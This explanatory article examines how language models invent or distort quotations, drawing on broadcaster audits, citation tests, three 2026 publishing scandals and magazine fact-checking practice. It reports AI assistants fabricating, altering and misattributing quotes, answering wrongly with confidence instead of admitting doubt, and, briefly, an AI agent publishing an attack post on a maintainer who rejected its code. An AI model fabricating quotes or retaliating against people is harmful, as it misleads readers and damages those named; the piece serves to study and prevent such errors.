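# What professional fact-checking teaches about stopping language models from inventing quotes

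## How language models come to invent quotes, and how often

Readers trust a direct quotation more than a summary because the quotation marks imply that somebody has a record of the person's exact words. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produce quotation marks just as easily when no such record exists. In 2026, for example, The New York Times published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quote from him, according to Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026), a running list of newsroom mishaps.

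Magazines have employed people to check quotes for about a century. How much of that work a machine could take over depends on how false quotes arise.

### Four kinds of false quote

Anyone who prints a quote vouches that this person said it, in these words, on this occasion, and meant roughly what the reader will take it to mean. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true.

Suppose a mayor, Anna Reyes, says at a council meeting in March, "We will close the library on Sundays. Nobody here wanted that." In June a radio host asks about her insomnia, and she replies, "I sleep fine now." A newspaper later profiles her. If the profile quotes her as saying "libraries are a luxury", which she never said, that is an invented quote. If it prints "We have to close the library on Sundays", that is an altered quote, because changing "will" to "have to" presents her decision as a necessity.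 A spliced quote would be "We will close the library on Sundays. I sleep fine now." Every word is hers, but the combination makes her sound callous about the closure. If the paper attributes "Nobody here wanted that" to the town treasurer, the words are real but the quote is misattributed.

A checker can settle all four by going to the source record, meaning the recording, transcript, letter, page or book in which the words were first set down. The splice needs the most careful checking, because someone who looks up the mayor's two sentences separately will find both, and will catch the problem only by noticing that they come from different months and answer different questions.

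### How a model writes a sentence

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. None of these steps involves looking up what a quoted person said. After *Mayor Reyes told the council: "We will close the library on*, for example, a model might put most of its probability on "Sundays", some on "weekends" and a little on "Fridays".

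The probability of a whole quote is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before it:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The chance of reproducing a quote exactly is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly as the quote gets longer. If a quote is 25 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the chance of getting the entire quote right is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. At 0.99 per token, it is still only about 78%. After a wrong token, the model continues from the text it has already produced, so the sentence stays fluent and nothing marks where it departs from the real quote.

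The probabilities come from training, in which the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the tokens that came next in the real text become more probable. A line from a famous speech appears thousands of times, so training makes its exact wording close to certain. The mayor's remark appears once or never, but the text contains many examples of other mayors regretting other closures. The model is therefore more likely to produce one of the thousands of sentences a mayor would typically say than the one this mayor said in March.

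Making the software always choose the most probable token, instead of picking with some randomness, doesn't stop it from inventing quotes. It then produces the most typical continuation, and real speech is often atypical. Invented quotes are also hard to detect by how they sound, because the probabilities more or less measure how much the words sound like the speaker.

### Quoting from memory and quoting from a document

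All of that describes a model quoting from memory, without a source document. Its weights hold tendencies to produce certain text, not an archive of articles. The link between a sentence and its speaker, date and page is one of these tendencies, and it may be weaker than the tendency to produce the wording itself. The typical errors are therefore large. The model invents a plausible sentence that nobody said, or attributes a real sentence to someone better known than the person who said it.

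In retrieval, the system searches the web or an archive and copies passages from the pages it finds into the model's input before the model writes. Having the exact words in the input makes the model much more likely to produce them. But the model still generates the quote token by token, so without an added constraint, the quote can differ from the page.

The BBC's audit *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (February 2025) describes how the assistant Perplexity altered a statement by the family of the singer Liam Payne after his death. The family had remembered his "kind, funny and brave soul", which Perplexity changed to "kind, loving, and brave". *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, gives a similar example. The trade union leader Sharon Graham had told the BBC that her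 members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity's version was "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". In both cases, Perplexity replaced a less expected word with a blander one. Two examples prove little, but the mechanism predicts errors in this direction.

Retrieval also fails in ways other than copying drift. The Perplexity answer that altered Graham's words also contained, under the heading "Key Quotes", a quote from a Birmingham City Council spokesperson that the BBC's evaluators could not find in the cited sources or anywhere else. Presumably the pages the system fetched held no such quote and the model made one up to fill the section. Models also attribute real quotes to the wrong person. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the article it cited correctly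 attributed the words to a Ukrainian minister. In other cases the quote and speaker are right but the citation is wrong. In an answer about the death of the broadcaster Michael Mosley, Perplexity quoted a police source whose words appear in a BBC article, but not in any of the articles it listed.

In one case, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war". According to Radio-Canada's evaluator, Trudeau's words were "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the chatbot probably took the phrase from them. A system that copied its documents flawlessly could have made the same mistake, because retrieval can at best link a quote to a page, and that page may be several steps removed from the original record.

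### Where a safeguard can sit

There are three points at which a developer or a publisher can intervene, and the mayor's library speech will do for all of them.

In training, which changes the model's weights, the developer can reward the model for reproducing the March transcript exactly or for abstaining, which means leaving the quote out or stating that it has none. But common training and test methods give a model more credit for guessing than for admitting that it doesn't know.

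During generation, the model's weights stay fixed, but the developer controls the input and can restrict the output. Retrieval adds the transcript to the input, and constrained decoding limits which tokens the model can choose next. For example, once the model has opened a quotation mark, the software could block every token that does not continue some passage of the transcript. The model then could not write "We have to close" as a quote, because "We" is followed only by "will" in the transcript.

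In post-hoc checking, a person or a program compares each quote in the finished text with the record. Magazine fact-checkers do this. One advantage is that it works on text from any author, human or machine.

All of this assumes that someone has the transcript and that it is genuine. A model forced to copy its source exactly will reproduce a forged document too, and checking a quote against a newspaper article won't catch the newspaper's mistakes.

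### What the broadcasters measured

For its audit, the BBC put 100 questions about the news to four assistants (ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity) on 5 and 6 December 2024. Each question began with a request to use BBC News sources where possible, and the BBC lifted the technical blocks that normally keep these assistants off its site. Forty-five BBC journalists graded the 362 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They graded answers on subjects they covered, and many of the answers cited the grader's own article. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers.

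The BBC reported that 13% of the quotes sourced from its articles were altered or absent from the article cited. It calculated this by dividing the eight faulty quotes its reviewers found by the 62 responses that contained BBC quotes. A response can contain several quotes, so the error rate per quote may well be lower than 13%. The sample is also small. Even if the eight faulty quotes were in eight separate responses, the true share of responses with a faulty quote could be anywhere from about 7% to 23%. And not every fault was a false quote in the sense used above, because "absent from the article cited" includes real words with the wrong link.

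The EBU study used a larger sample. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the same four assistants in 14 languages, this time using the free versions. The organizers chose questions that audiences had searched for and did not try to trick the assistants. The 271 journalists who graded the 2,709 answers could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or don't know. "Significant" meant roughly that the fault could materially mislead a reader. About 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. The most common kind was unsupported or missing sources, at 31% of answers.

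Direct quotes appeared in 1,053 of the answers. The published counts for the accuracy of those quotes work out as follows:

| Assistant | Answers with quotes | Significant issues | Some issues | No issues | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 8 (4%) | 43 (23%) | 134 (71%) | 5 (3%) |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 28 (11%) | 65 (25%) | 158 (60%) | 11 (4%) |
| Perplexity | 311 | 33 (11%) | 80 (26%) | 192 (62%) | 6 (2%) |
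| Gemini | 290 | 59 (20%) | 103 (36%) | 99 (34%) | 29 (10%) |
| All four | 1,053 | 128 (12%) | 291 (28%) | 583 (55%) | 51 (5%) |

The EBU's headline figure is the 12%, but the next column matters as much for a comparison with professional fact-checking, because a checker who finds "have to" where the tape has "will" does not let it pass even if few readers would be misled. Journalists found some fault with the quotes in 419 of 1,053 answers, or 40%. Some of those faults will be trivial, and the published counts do not separate a changed comma from a changed verb, so the rate by a magazine's standard lies somewhere between 12% and 40%.

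In the EBU's tables, graders marked a quote problem as significant in 128 cases. In 87 of these, about two-thirds, the assistant was citing journalism from the grader's own organization, and the grader found that the quote did not match. Retrieving and linking to a source evidently does not guarantee that the quoted words came from it.

The study has weaknesses. The graders worked for organizations with a grievance against the companies whose products they were grading, although the organizers hid the assistants' names and project teams reviewed every significant finding. Graders compared quotes with the cited source, so they could miss errors in the source itself. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), the companion guide that the BBC and the EBU built from these answers, defines fabricated quotes, altered quotes, quotes with the wrong speaker and verbatim passages that lack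 quotation marks. It has no entry for splices, which join real sentences from different occasions. These audits didn't count splices, so nobody knows how often assistants produce them.

The results are also dated. The free ChatGPT of mid-2025 ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as the default by the time the EBU published. Answers to the BBC's own questions improved somewhat between the two rounds. The share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. But accuracy did not improve for ChatGPT or Perplexity, and the comparison does not report quotes separately.

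A proper repeat of the study would show whether quotes have improved since. According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers the EBU's push for AI regulation in Geneva in July 2026, still cites the October 2025 study. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun a newer audit, asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 of the questions and describes many reliable answers, along with outdated facts and a few clear inconsistencies. The accuracy of quotes is not one of its five scoring criteria, but the inconsistency still matters for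 quotes because a chatbot that gives an editor the right quote one day may give a different one the next.

### Finding the source of a quote

A checker often has to work in the opposite direction, from the words to their source. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested how well chatbots do this. They took an excerpt from each of ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked eight chatbots with web search to name the article's headline, publisher, date and link. They used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results, so an ordinary search engine could already find the source.

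The chatbots got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. The chatbots rarely signaled doubt when they were wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, but it expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers and never declined to give one. A year later, a Tow Center writer whom an AI tool had misquoted judged in *Did I Really Say That?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) that the citation problem was not improving. The article has no new test results, so this is the writer's informed opinion.

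For quote checking, the Tow test is in some ways more worrying than the audits. It suggests that in early 2025, asking one of these chatbots where a quote came from was a poor way to verify it, and that a wrong answer would usually include a headline and a link.

### What developers measure

Of the tests AI companies run themselves, OpenAI's PersonQA is the closest to this subject. It uses questions about public figures to measure how often a model states false things about real people. PersonQA doesn't test quotes, but it does test whether a model attaches the right facts to the right name, which is also a weak point when models quote from memory.

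In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for its o3 and o4-mini models, published in April 2025, OpenAI reported false answers on 33% of PersonQA questions for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. Correct answers were 59% for o3, 47% for o1 and 36% for o4-mini. Compared with o1, o3 gave more correct answers and more false ones because it attempted nearly every question. The remaining questions, on which the models presumably gave no real answer, made up 8% of the total for o3 and 37% for o1.

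Later figures from OpenAI are better but measure something different. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company counted false claims in answers to ordinary ChatGPT requests with web search switched on, and reported that the model's reasoning version made 65% fewer than o3. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models. A lower error rate across all claims also doesn't show whether quotes have become more accurate, because a quote has to match the original word for word, which a paraphrase doesn't.

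The EBU's graders also found that the assistants rarely left a question unanswered. The four assistants declined 17 times across 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, including the extra local questions that some broadcasters added. In the BBC's earlier round, the rate was 3%.

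## Three publishing failures of 2026: Ars Technica, Peter Vandermeersch and "The Future of Truth"

A writer who asks one of these assistants for quotes will therefore nearly always get some, and has to check whether they are real. In the first half of 2026, three experienced people published such quotes without checking them. One covered AI for a technology site, one had been editor-in-chief of a national newspaper, and one had written a book about what AI does to truth. Each has since explained in public how the false quotes got into his work. Their explanations are unusually detailed, but they come from the people responsible and aren't always consistent with the quotes.

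### Ars Technica

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change that appeared to come from an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to act online with little supervision. A post attacking him by name then appeared on the agent's website, and Shambaugh described what happened on his blog. Condé Nast's technology site Ars Technica covered the story on Friday 13 February and quoted from his blog.

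Some of those quotes were false. In one, Shambaugh supposedly warned that inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduced another, in which he supposedly said that communities built on "trust and volunteer effort" would need new tools and norms. Shambaugh pointed out in a follow-up post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that he had written neither and that Ars had not contacted him. The false quotes resemble his views but are blander than what he wrote in that post, where he warned that one person with a hundred agents could gather information, add fake details and defame thousands of people.

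Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, took full responsibility in a statement that Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reprinted. He was in bed with COVID and a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's latest post to a draft from the day before. He tried an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to extract "relevant verbatim source material" for his outline. The tool refused to process the post, which he attributed to content rules triggered by its description of harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and "inadvertently ended up with" a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words. He copied it into his notes and then into the article as quotes, without checking it against the blog.

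Before Ars had explained anything, Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotes after failing to open his blog, which blocks AI programs that collect web pages. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* combined this guess with Edwards's account, saying that the block caused Claude's error and ChatGPT then invented the quotes. But Edwards said that Claude had refused because of the content, and that he had pasted the text in himself. His is the only first-hand account, so it deserves more weight, although he wrote it while ill and did not reproduce the exchange with ChatGPT.

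The right safeguard depends on which version is correct. If the chatbot couldn't open the page, it generated the quotes without the post's text, and the remedy is to make it report the failure. If Edwards's account is correct, ChatGPT had Shambaugh's exact words in its input, but Edwards had asked a question about the post rather than requesting an extract, so nothing required it to copy them exactly. Only making sure the model had the document would not have helped in that case.

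The article also carried the byline of the gaming editor Kyle Orland, who according to Edwards had trusted him to supply accurate quotes. The false quotes were online for 102 minutes, from 2:40 to 4:22 p.m. Eastern time, according to the site's retraction notice, which MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026) quotes. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) mistakenly gives the date of the editor's note, two days later, as the date of the removal. Before the article came down, readers, including members of the site's forum, noticed that the quotes weren't in the blog post it linked to. Edwards said he asked his boss to pull the piece once he realized what had happened.

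Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, apologized and wrote that a review of recent work had found no other cases. The site's policy forbade AI-generated material unless it was labeled as a demonstration. Harrison Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards had lost his job by the end of February. Fisher's note did not explain how the quotes had passed editing. A blogger who often cites the site asked in Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* whether Ars Technica had any proofreading step for comparing quotations with their source.

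### Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter

Peter Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper NRC, then ran the Irish branch of its owner, the publisher Mediahuis. In October 2025 Mediahuis made him its first "Journalism and Society" fellow, and he wrote a newsletter about the practice of journalism. By March he had written 53 pieces, more than two a week. NRC found fake quotes in 15 of them, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026).

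According to *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026), Vandermeersch used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's NotebookLM to summarize long reports, then wrote from the summaries without going back to the reports. He said the models produced "irresistible quotes". He also said he should have presented the words as paraphrases, and that some reflected his own interpretation.

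These are two different errors. In one, the model puts quotation marks around words nobody said, and the writer believes the quote is real. In the other, the model gives a fair summary in its own words, and the writer adds the quotation marks. No improvement to the model would prevent the second error, because the summary was already fair. Vandermeersch's statement does not separate the two, so it doesn't show how many of the false quotes the software invented.

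Neither version explains the post that got him caught. In early March the Dutch freelance journalist Menno van den Bos read Vandermeersch's piece about "Journalism 2050", an issue of the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), suspected that AI had distorted it, and contacted the magazine. The piece quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists. According to CJR, none of them appeared anywhere in the project except one who cohosts its podcast, so there was nothing to paraphrase. A model summarizing the issue probably added well-known people who talk about the future of journalism, along with the sort of thing they say. That would be quoting from memory during a task that was supposed to be based on a document.

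The podcast's cohost, who wrote the CJR article, spent some time looking for the remark about "immersive knowledge" that Vandermeersch had attributed to them. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, pointed to someone else's speech. That speech did quote the cohost, but on a different subject, and a hurried checker might have accepted it as the source.

Van den Bos then examined the rest of the newsletter. NRC reported that some quotes did not appear in the news articles and scientific studies Vandermeersch had cited for them. Seven of the people he quoted confirmed that they had never made the statements attributed to them. Their denials are stronger evidence than a failed search, because a quote missing from a study could still come from an interview.

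Months earlier, in 2025, Vandermeersch had learned that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotes. He used AI less afterwards but did not correct the articles. A published correction might have led him, or a reader, to check his others. Mediahuis suspended him from the fellowship. Its chief executive, Gert Ysebaert, said the company had strict AI rules requiring "diligence, human oversight and transparency", according to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*. Vandermeersch himself seems to have been the person overseeing the AI for this newsletter.

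### Steven Rosenbaum's book

*The Future of Truth*, by the media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum, came out in May 2026 from an imprint of BenBella Books. Far more people had read it before publication than read the newsletter or the Ars article in draft. Rosenbaum (2026) writes in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, an essay for Fortune, that the manuscript went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Harbinger (2026) says in *Steven Rosenbaum*, the notes to a podcast interview, that about 30 people worked on it. The Nobel laureate Maria Ressa wrote the foreword, and Wired published an excerpt. A critic for Kirkus had called the book "brisk, conversational", according to Kirkus Reviews' *New Book on AI Contains Fake AI-Generated Quotes*, published after the scandal broke.

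Five days after publication, Benjamin Mullin, a media reporter at The New York Times, asked Rosenbaum for the source of a quote from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American military's research agency. Two days later, the Times reported that the sections it had reviewed contained more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotes. Rosenbaum at first acknowledged "a handful". He later counted 26, although Harbinger's notes give about 20.

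The Times report, which ran elsewhere as the Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, shows that the quotes were false in different ways:

- Rosenbaum quoted the technology journalist Kara Swisher as writing that an advanced language model "is like a mirror". She told the Times that she never said it.
- He took two quotes, supposedly, from *How Emotions Are Made* by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. Neither is in the book, and Barrett said they were also wrong. One had her saying that emotions "aren't just reactions to truth", but she does not think emotions are reactions at all.
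- A quote from Meredith Broussard of New York University was genuine, but she had said it in a 2023 radio interview and not, as Rosenbaum's book had it, in *Artificial Unintelligence*.
- The philosopher Lee McIntyre had indeed written or said "a form of ideological supremacy". He had not said the rest of the quote, about displacing truth "as a societal value", in those words.

Rosenbaum says AI tools changed the text during editing. He wrote that the early hallucinations were easy to catch because they came with dead links, false DOIs (the identifiers of academic papers) or no source. Later, over 15 months of editing, the AI "fixed" some quotes that it "felt it could improve". When a writer asks a model to polish a paragraph, it usually generates the whole paragraph again, including any quotes. Unless the writer or the software protects the quotes, the model may reword them too.

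Small risks add up when a writer repeatedly uses a model to polish a draft. Suppose, hypothetically, that each round leaves a given quote intact 98% of the time. After five rounds, the chance that the quote is still intact is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. In a manuscript with 200 quotes, about 19 would have changed, and each would still have its old citation.

So polishing could in principle do damage on the scale that Rosenbaum found, but it explains some of the Times's examples much better than others. The McIntyre quote has a real opening and a rewritten or added ending, as one would expect from polishing. The Broussard quote looks like a research error, because its wording is intact but its source is wrong. To produce the Barrett quotes, the editing software would have had to replace her claims as well as her words. A simpler explanation is that a chatbot invented them when Rosenbaum was looking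 for material, or while it was summarizing documents for him, which he says he also used AI to do.

Swisher's case is less clear. Rosenbaum writes that he has quoted her correctly in the new edition and confirmed the wording with her by text message. This shows that there was a real remark he could use, but it doesn't show that an earlier draft contained it. Old drafts could settle the question for each quote. If one draft has the genuine version and the next has a false one, editing introduced the error.

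Rosenbaum paid for a page-by-page correction and has published a revised edition of the book. In November he was advising people to click on every link a chatbot supplies and confirm that the exact words are on the page. His Fortune essay contains a milder form of the same problem. He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply as a quote from "ChatGPT, OpenAI". ChatGPT may well have produced those words, but its output is not a statement by OpenAI.

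### Extracting, summarizing and polishing

The three writers were using AI for different jobs, and the jobs call for checks at different times.

Edwards wanted exact words, but his first tool gave him nothing and his second gave him a paraphrase, which he mistook for the extract he had asked for. He could best have caught this when he put the words into his notes. Once they were in an outline under the heading of source material, nothing distinguished them from quotes he had copied by hand. The popular version of the story, in which the chatbot could not read the page, would also have left false quotes in his notes.

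A summary is a bad source of quotes even when it is accurate, because it replaces the original words with fewer ones. A writer can use it to find which page of a report to read. The New York Times made the same mistake in the Poilievre case on Tobitt's list, even though it, unlike Vandermeersch, has many editors.

Polishing is the most awkward of the three for a publisher because it can introduce errors into a quote that someone has already checked. An editor might compare a quote with Barrett's book in March and find it correct, but if the author runs the chapter through a chatbot in April, the editor's check no longer shows that the quote is accurate. Someone therefore has to check the wording after the last AI edit, or the author has to prevent the AI from changing the quotes.

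### What the sources would have shown

In the Ars case, the source record was a public blog post about two pages long, and the article linked to it. A search for any distinctive phrase from the false quotes would have found nothing. It would have taken about a minute. (Software can do this, too.)

For Vandermeersch's newsletter, NRC and van den Bos did the comparison themselves, and it worked. For the "Journalism 2050" post, searching the issue for the speakers' names would have been enough to show that something was wrong, even without checking the quotes.

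The quotes in Rosenbaum's book take a bit more care to check. A search of *How Emotions Are Made* would have exposed both Barrett quotes. A search of Broussard's book would not have found her quote either, but her words were real, and the checker would have had to keep looking until they found the radio interview. The first few words of the McIntyre quote are genuine, so a checker has to compare the whole quote with the source. No search can prove that Swisher never said the words attributed to her, but she answered the Times's question by text message.

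The anonymous DARPA researcher is the exception, because a checker has no name to look up and nobody to call, and must rely on what the author can produce. Mullin asked for a citation. That is a good test with an honest author but a weak one against an author willing to forge evidence, as Stephen Glass was at The New Republic.

In all of these comparisons, the checker has to use the original source, not the writer's notes. A checker who had asked Edwards for his notes would have found Shambaugh's supposed words there, exactly as they appeared in the article.

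### Why nobody looked

Some of the reasons are ordinary. Edwards was ill and in a hurry, and Vandermeersch was publishing more than twice a week. But Rosenbaum had 15 months and many helpers, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation.

Nothing about the false quotes looked suspicious. McIntyre told the Times that the ideas in the quotes it had flagged were "concordant with my work". If McIntyre himself found the ideas acceptable, a copy editor would not have questioned them. Rosenbaum says his editors and proofreaders challenged citations, and they caught the ones with dead links or no sources. This checking establishes whether a source exists, and Barrett's and Broussard's books do exist, so the quotes passed. Experience with crude hallucinations may have made matters worse by teaching everyone involved to expect an AI error to look like a broken link.

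It also didn't help much that all three men knew chatbots invent things. Vandermeersch said he had repeatedly warned colleagues about exactly this mistake. But a writer can know the risk and still not recognize a false quote. Models are best at producing quotes that sound right, and a writer who checks only the doubtful ones will miss these, so every quote has to be checked.

Publishers' rules mostly addressed whether AI had written the text, not whether the quotes were real. Ars had a clear policy on AI-generated material, and Edwards insisted that he and Orland had written the article themselves, which may be true of everything except the quotes. Book publishers have also been worrying about authorship. Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* recounts how Hachette withdrew a forthcoming horror novel in March after online sleuths accused its author of using AI to write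 parts of it, which the author denied. Publishers can reasonably ask whether a machine wrote the prose, but the answer doesn't show whether Barrett wrote a particular sentence. Rosenbaum had disclosed in his acknowledgments that he used AI, but that didn't prompt anyone to check his quotes.

According to CJR, in the same week as the Vandermeersch story, a new book by the British commentator Matt Goodwin appeared to contain made-up quotes, and some of its citations had ChatGPT's name in the web address. Such traces help a checker, but they are easy to remove, deliberately or by accident.

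Finally, nobody had the job of comparing the quotes with their sources. Orland relied on Edwards. Rosenbaum's editors worked on his prose and his citations, and he accepts that catching the false quotes was up to him. Adding readers does not fix this if each assumes that someone else has opened the sources. The work would also have been manageable. Rosenbaum's book has more than 400 citations, and at ten minutes each, one person could check 400 of them in about 67 hours, or less than two working weeks.

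## The New Yorker's checking department and the Masson lawsuit

Nearly 30 people work in The New Yorker's checking department, according to *What's a Fact Anyway*, an article by McIntosh, who heads the department. They check the poems, cartoons and captions as well as the reporting. The department had only eight checkers before Tina Brown became editor in 1992, according to *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*, a 2002 lecture by Canby, who ran the department at the time.

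The department's hardest test was a lawsuit over quotes. In December 1983 the magazine published Janet Malcolm's two-part profile of the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson, who sued, claiming that she had invented or distorted things he said. The case lasted until 1996 and led to a U.S. Supreme Court ruling, *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), on when an altered quote counts as false. The editors and the checker also had to explain under oath what they had checked and what they had taken on trust.

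### From the proof to the printed article

*How fact-checking and reporting mix* (Williams, 2020) introduces a panel discussion in which Alexandra Schwartz, a former New Yorker checker, described how checkers work. A checker begins by underlining every fact on a proof, including names, spellings, dates and statements, so most of the article ends up underlined. After verifying each item, the checker crosses it out with a squiggly line.

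For every underlined item, the checker asks, "How do we know?" The source can be less direct than the prose suggests. Suppose a profile of Anna Reyes, the imaginary mayor, says she slammed a door after the council voted on the library. The writer wasn't there and heard about it from an aide, who had heard about it from the treasurer. The checker needs to reach the treasurer, who was in the room, because the aide can only confirm having heard the story. Jonathan Blitzer, another former checker on the panel, was shocked to learn how writers built some of his favorite scenes. A drug chase might come from a YouTube clip, part of an interview with an official and a photograph of the street.

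To answer such questions, the checker takes over the writer's documents and contacts, including those of unnamed sources, and, since the 1990s, the writer's notes, recordings and transcripts. The checker then calls nearly everyone who appears in the article, both to confirm facts and to warn them about what is coming, so that they can object while the magazine can still change it. Canby compared this to setting off "a series of controlled explosions" before publication instead of after it.

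Disputes go back to the writer and the editor. The Atlantic's checkers work in much the same way. Rolzhausen (2023) gives an example from her own checking there in *Word by Word, Line by Line*. In a 2015 article about the Islamic State, Graeme Wood had credited a claim to friends of Musa Cerantonio, an Australian known for guiding foreigners to the group. Cerantonio told Rolzhausen that the person was somebody he communicated with in chat rooms, not a friend. Wood realized who it was, and they changed the attribution to "a Western convert within the group's ranks". Rolzhausen advises checkers to bring alternative wording for every problem they raise. If she can't think of any, she often finds she hasn't fully understood the problem.

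When the evidence stays incomplete, the writer can hedge, for example by writing that the mayor slammed the door "according to one person in the room". Other details have no witness except the writer, such as the mayor's hands shaking during a private interview. The New Yorker's checkers mark these "on author", meaning on the author's authority. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc* (Lynch, 1993), the trial judge noted that the proofs of Malcolm's article carried this mark beside some facts. The mark shows editors, but not readers, where an article rests on trust. Checkers don't use it lightly. When Jiayang Fan, a checker who became a staff writer, wrote that a sense of malaise had come over her during an interview, her checker asked whether she had documentation for it.

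The time checking takes varies widely. Canby and a colleague spent two months on the magazine's excerpts from *A Bright Shining Lie*, Neil Sheehan's book about the Vietnam War. They went to Sheehan's house near Washington, where he kept his sources in 25 file cabinets, and found nothing to correct. Under Brown, a 10,000-word article might arrive on a Thursday and go to press the following Wednesday, and teams of checkers sometimes worked through the night. Even so, Canby called mistakes "inevitable and constant".

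### Two checks for one quote

Suppose an article quotes Mayor Reyes as saying, "Sunday visits to the library have halved since 2020." A checker has to use the recording to find out whether she said this and the library's visitor counts to find out whether it is true. Both checks are necessary because a genuine quote printed without comment can spread a false number, and an invented quote can match the visitor counts.

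In 1983 The New Yorker's checkers verified the facts within quotations but not the quotations themselves, as their manual instructed. The magazine introduced this manual, the checkers' "bible", at the trial. The checkers also had little to check the wording against because, according to Canby, writers at that time gave the department books, clippings and phone numbers, but not their notes.

That leaves a large gap, because many quotes contain no outside fact. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying of a sentence in one of his lectures, "I don't know why I put it in." No library or expert can confirm that, so a checker can only look for a record of the conversation or ask the speaker.

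### Reading quotes back to the speaker

The New Yorker's checkers go over the information in a quote with the speaker but never read out the words. Canby explained that people don't like how they sound, so even someone who said the words will claim to have meant something else. Frederick Taylor of The Wall Street Journal, an expert witness at the trial, testified that journalists generally don't check quotes with the people quoted. The reason Lynch recorded is that many speakers don't believe they said the words, while others regret them or want to put them more artfully. Writers worry about this too. One told Fan that she had worked hard to get her quotes and bluntly asked her not to ruin them.

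The Atlantic, by contrast, reviews quotes with the sources, which is one of the seven steps in Rolzhausen's account of its routine. Sources can't veto a quote, but if they object, the checker goes back to see whether it is accurate, has the right speaker and appears in a fair context.

Both magazines have a point, and the choice between their approaches depends on which error is more likely. A speaker who regrets a true quote and a speaker who has just heard a false one may both say, "I never said that." The checker can tell them apart only by consulting the source record. If there is a recording, reading the quote aloud does little harm, because the checker can use the recording to disprove a false denial. If the only record is the writer's notes, the magazine may lose a true quote because its speaker is embarrassed.

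But The New Yorker's indirect method has a serious weakness when language models invent the quotes. A paraphrased question confirms only the idea, which a model usually gets right. If a checker at Ars Technica had asked Scott Shambaugh whether communities built on trust would need new norms, he might well have said yes. Reading him the exact words would have given him a chance to object to them.

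### What the magazine checked in 1983

Masson was projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives until he lost the job after a 1981 lecture attacking psychoanalysis. Malcolm recorded more than 40 hours of interviews with him. Her profile made him look arrogant and reckless, largely through long quotes. Readers find that kind of portrait especially convincing because, as the U.S. Supreme Court later observed, people readily believe statements that damage the person making them.

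Nancy Franklin, a checker, called Masson before publication. He later claimed that the conversation was short and angry, that he had pointed out many errors and asked to review his quotes, and that he was promised a call back that never came. Franklin remembered a long, uneventful call and no such promise. Telephone records showed that the call lasted 45 minutes, and Lynch found her an extremely credible witness.

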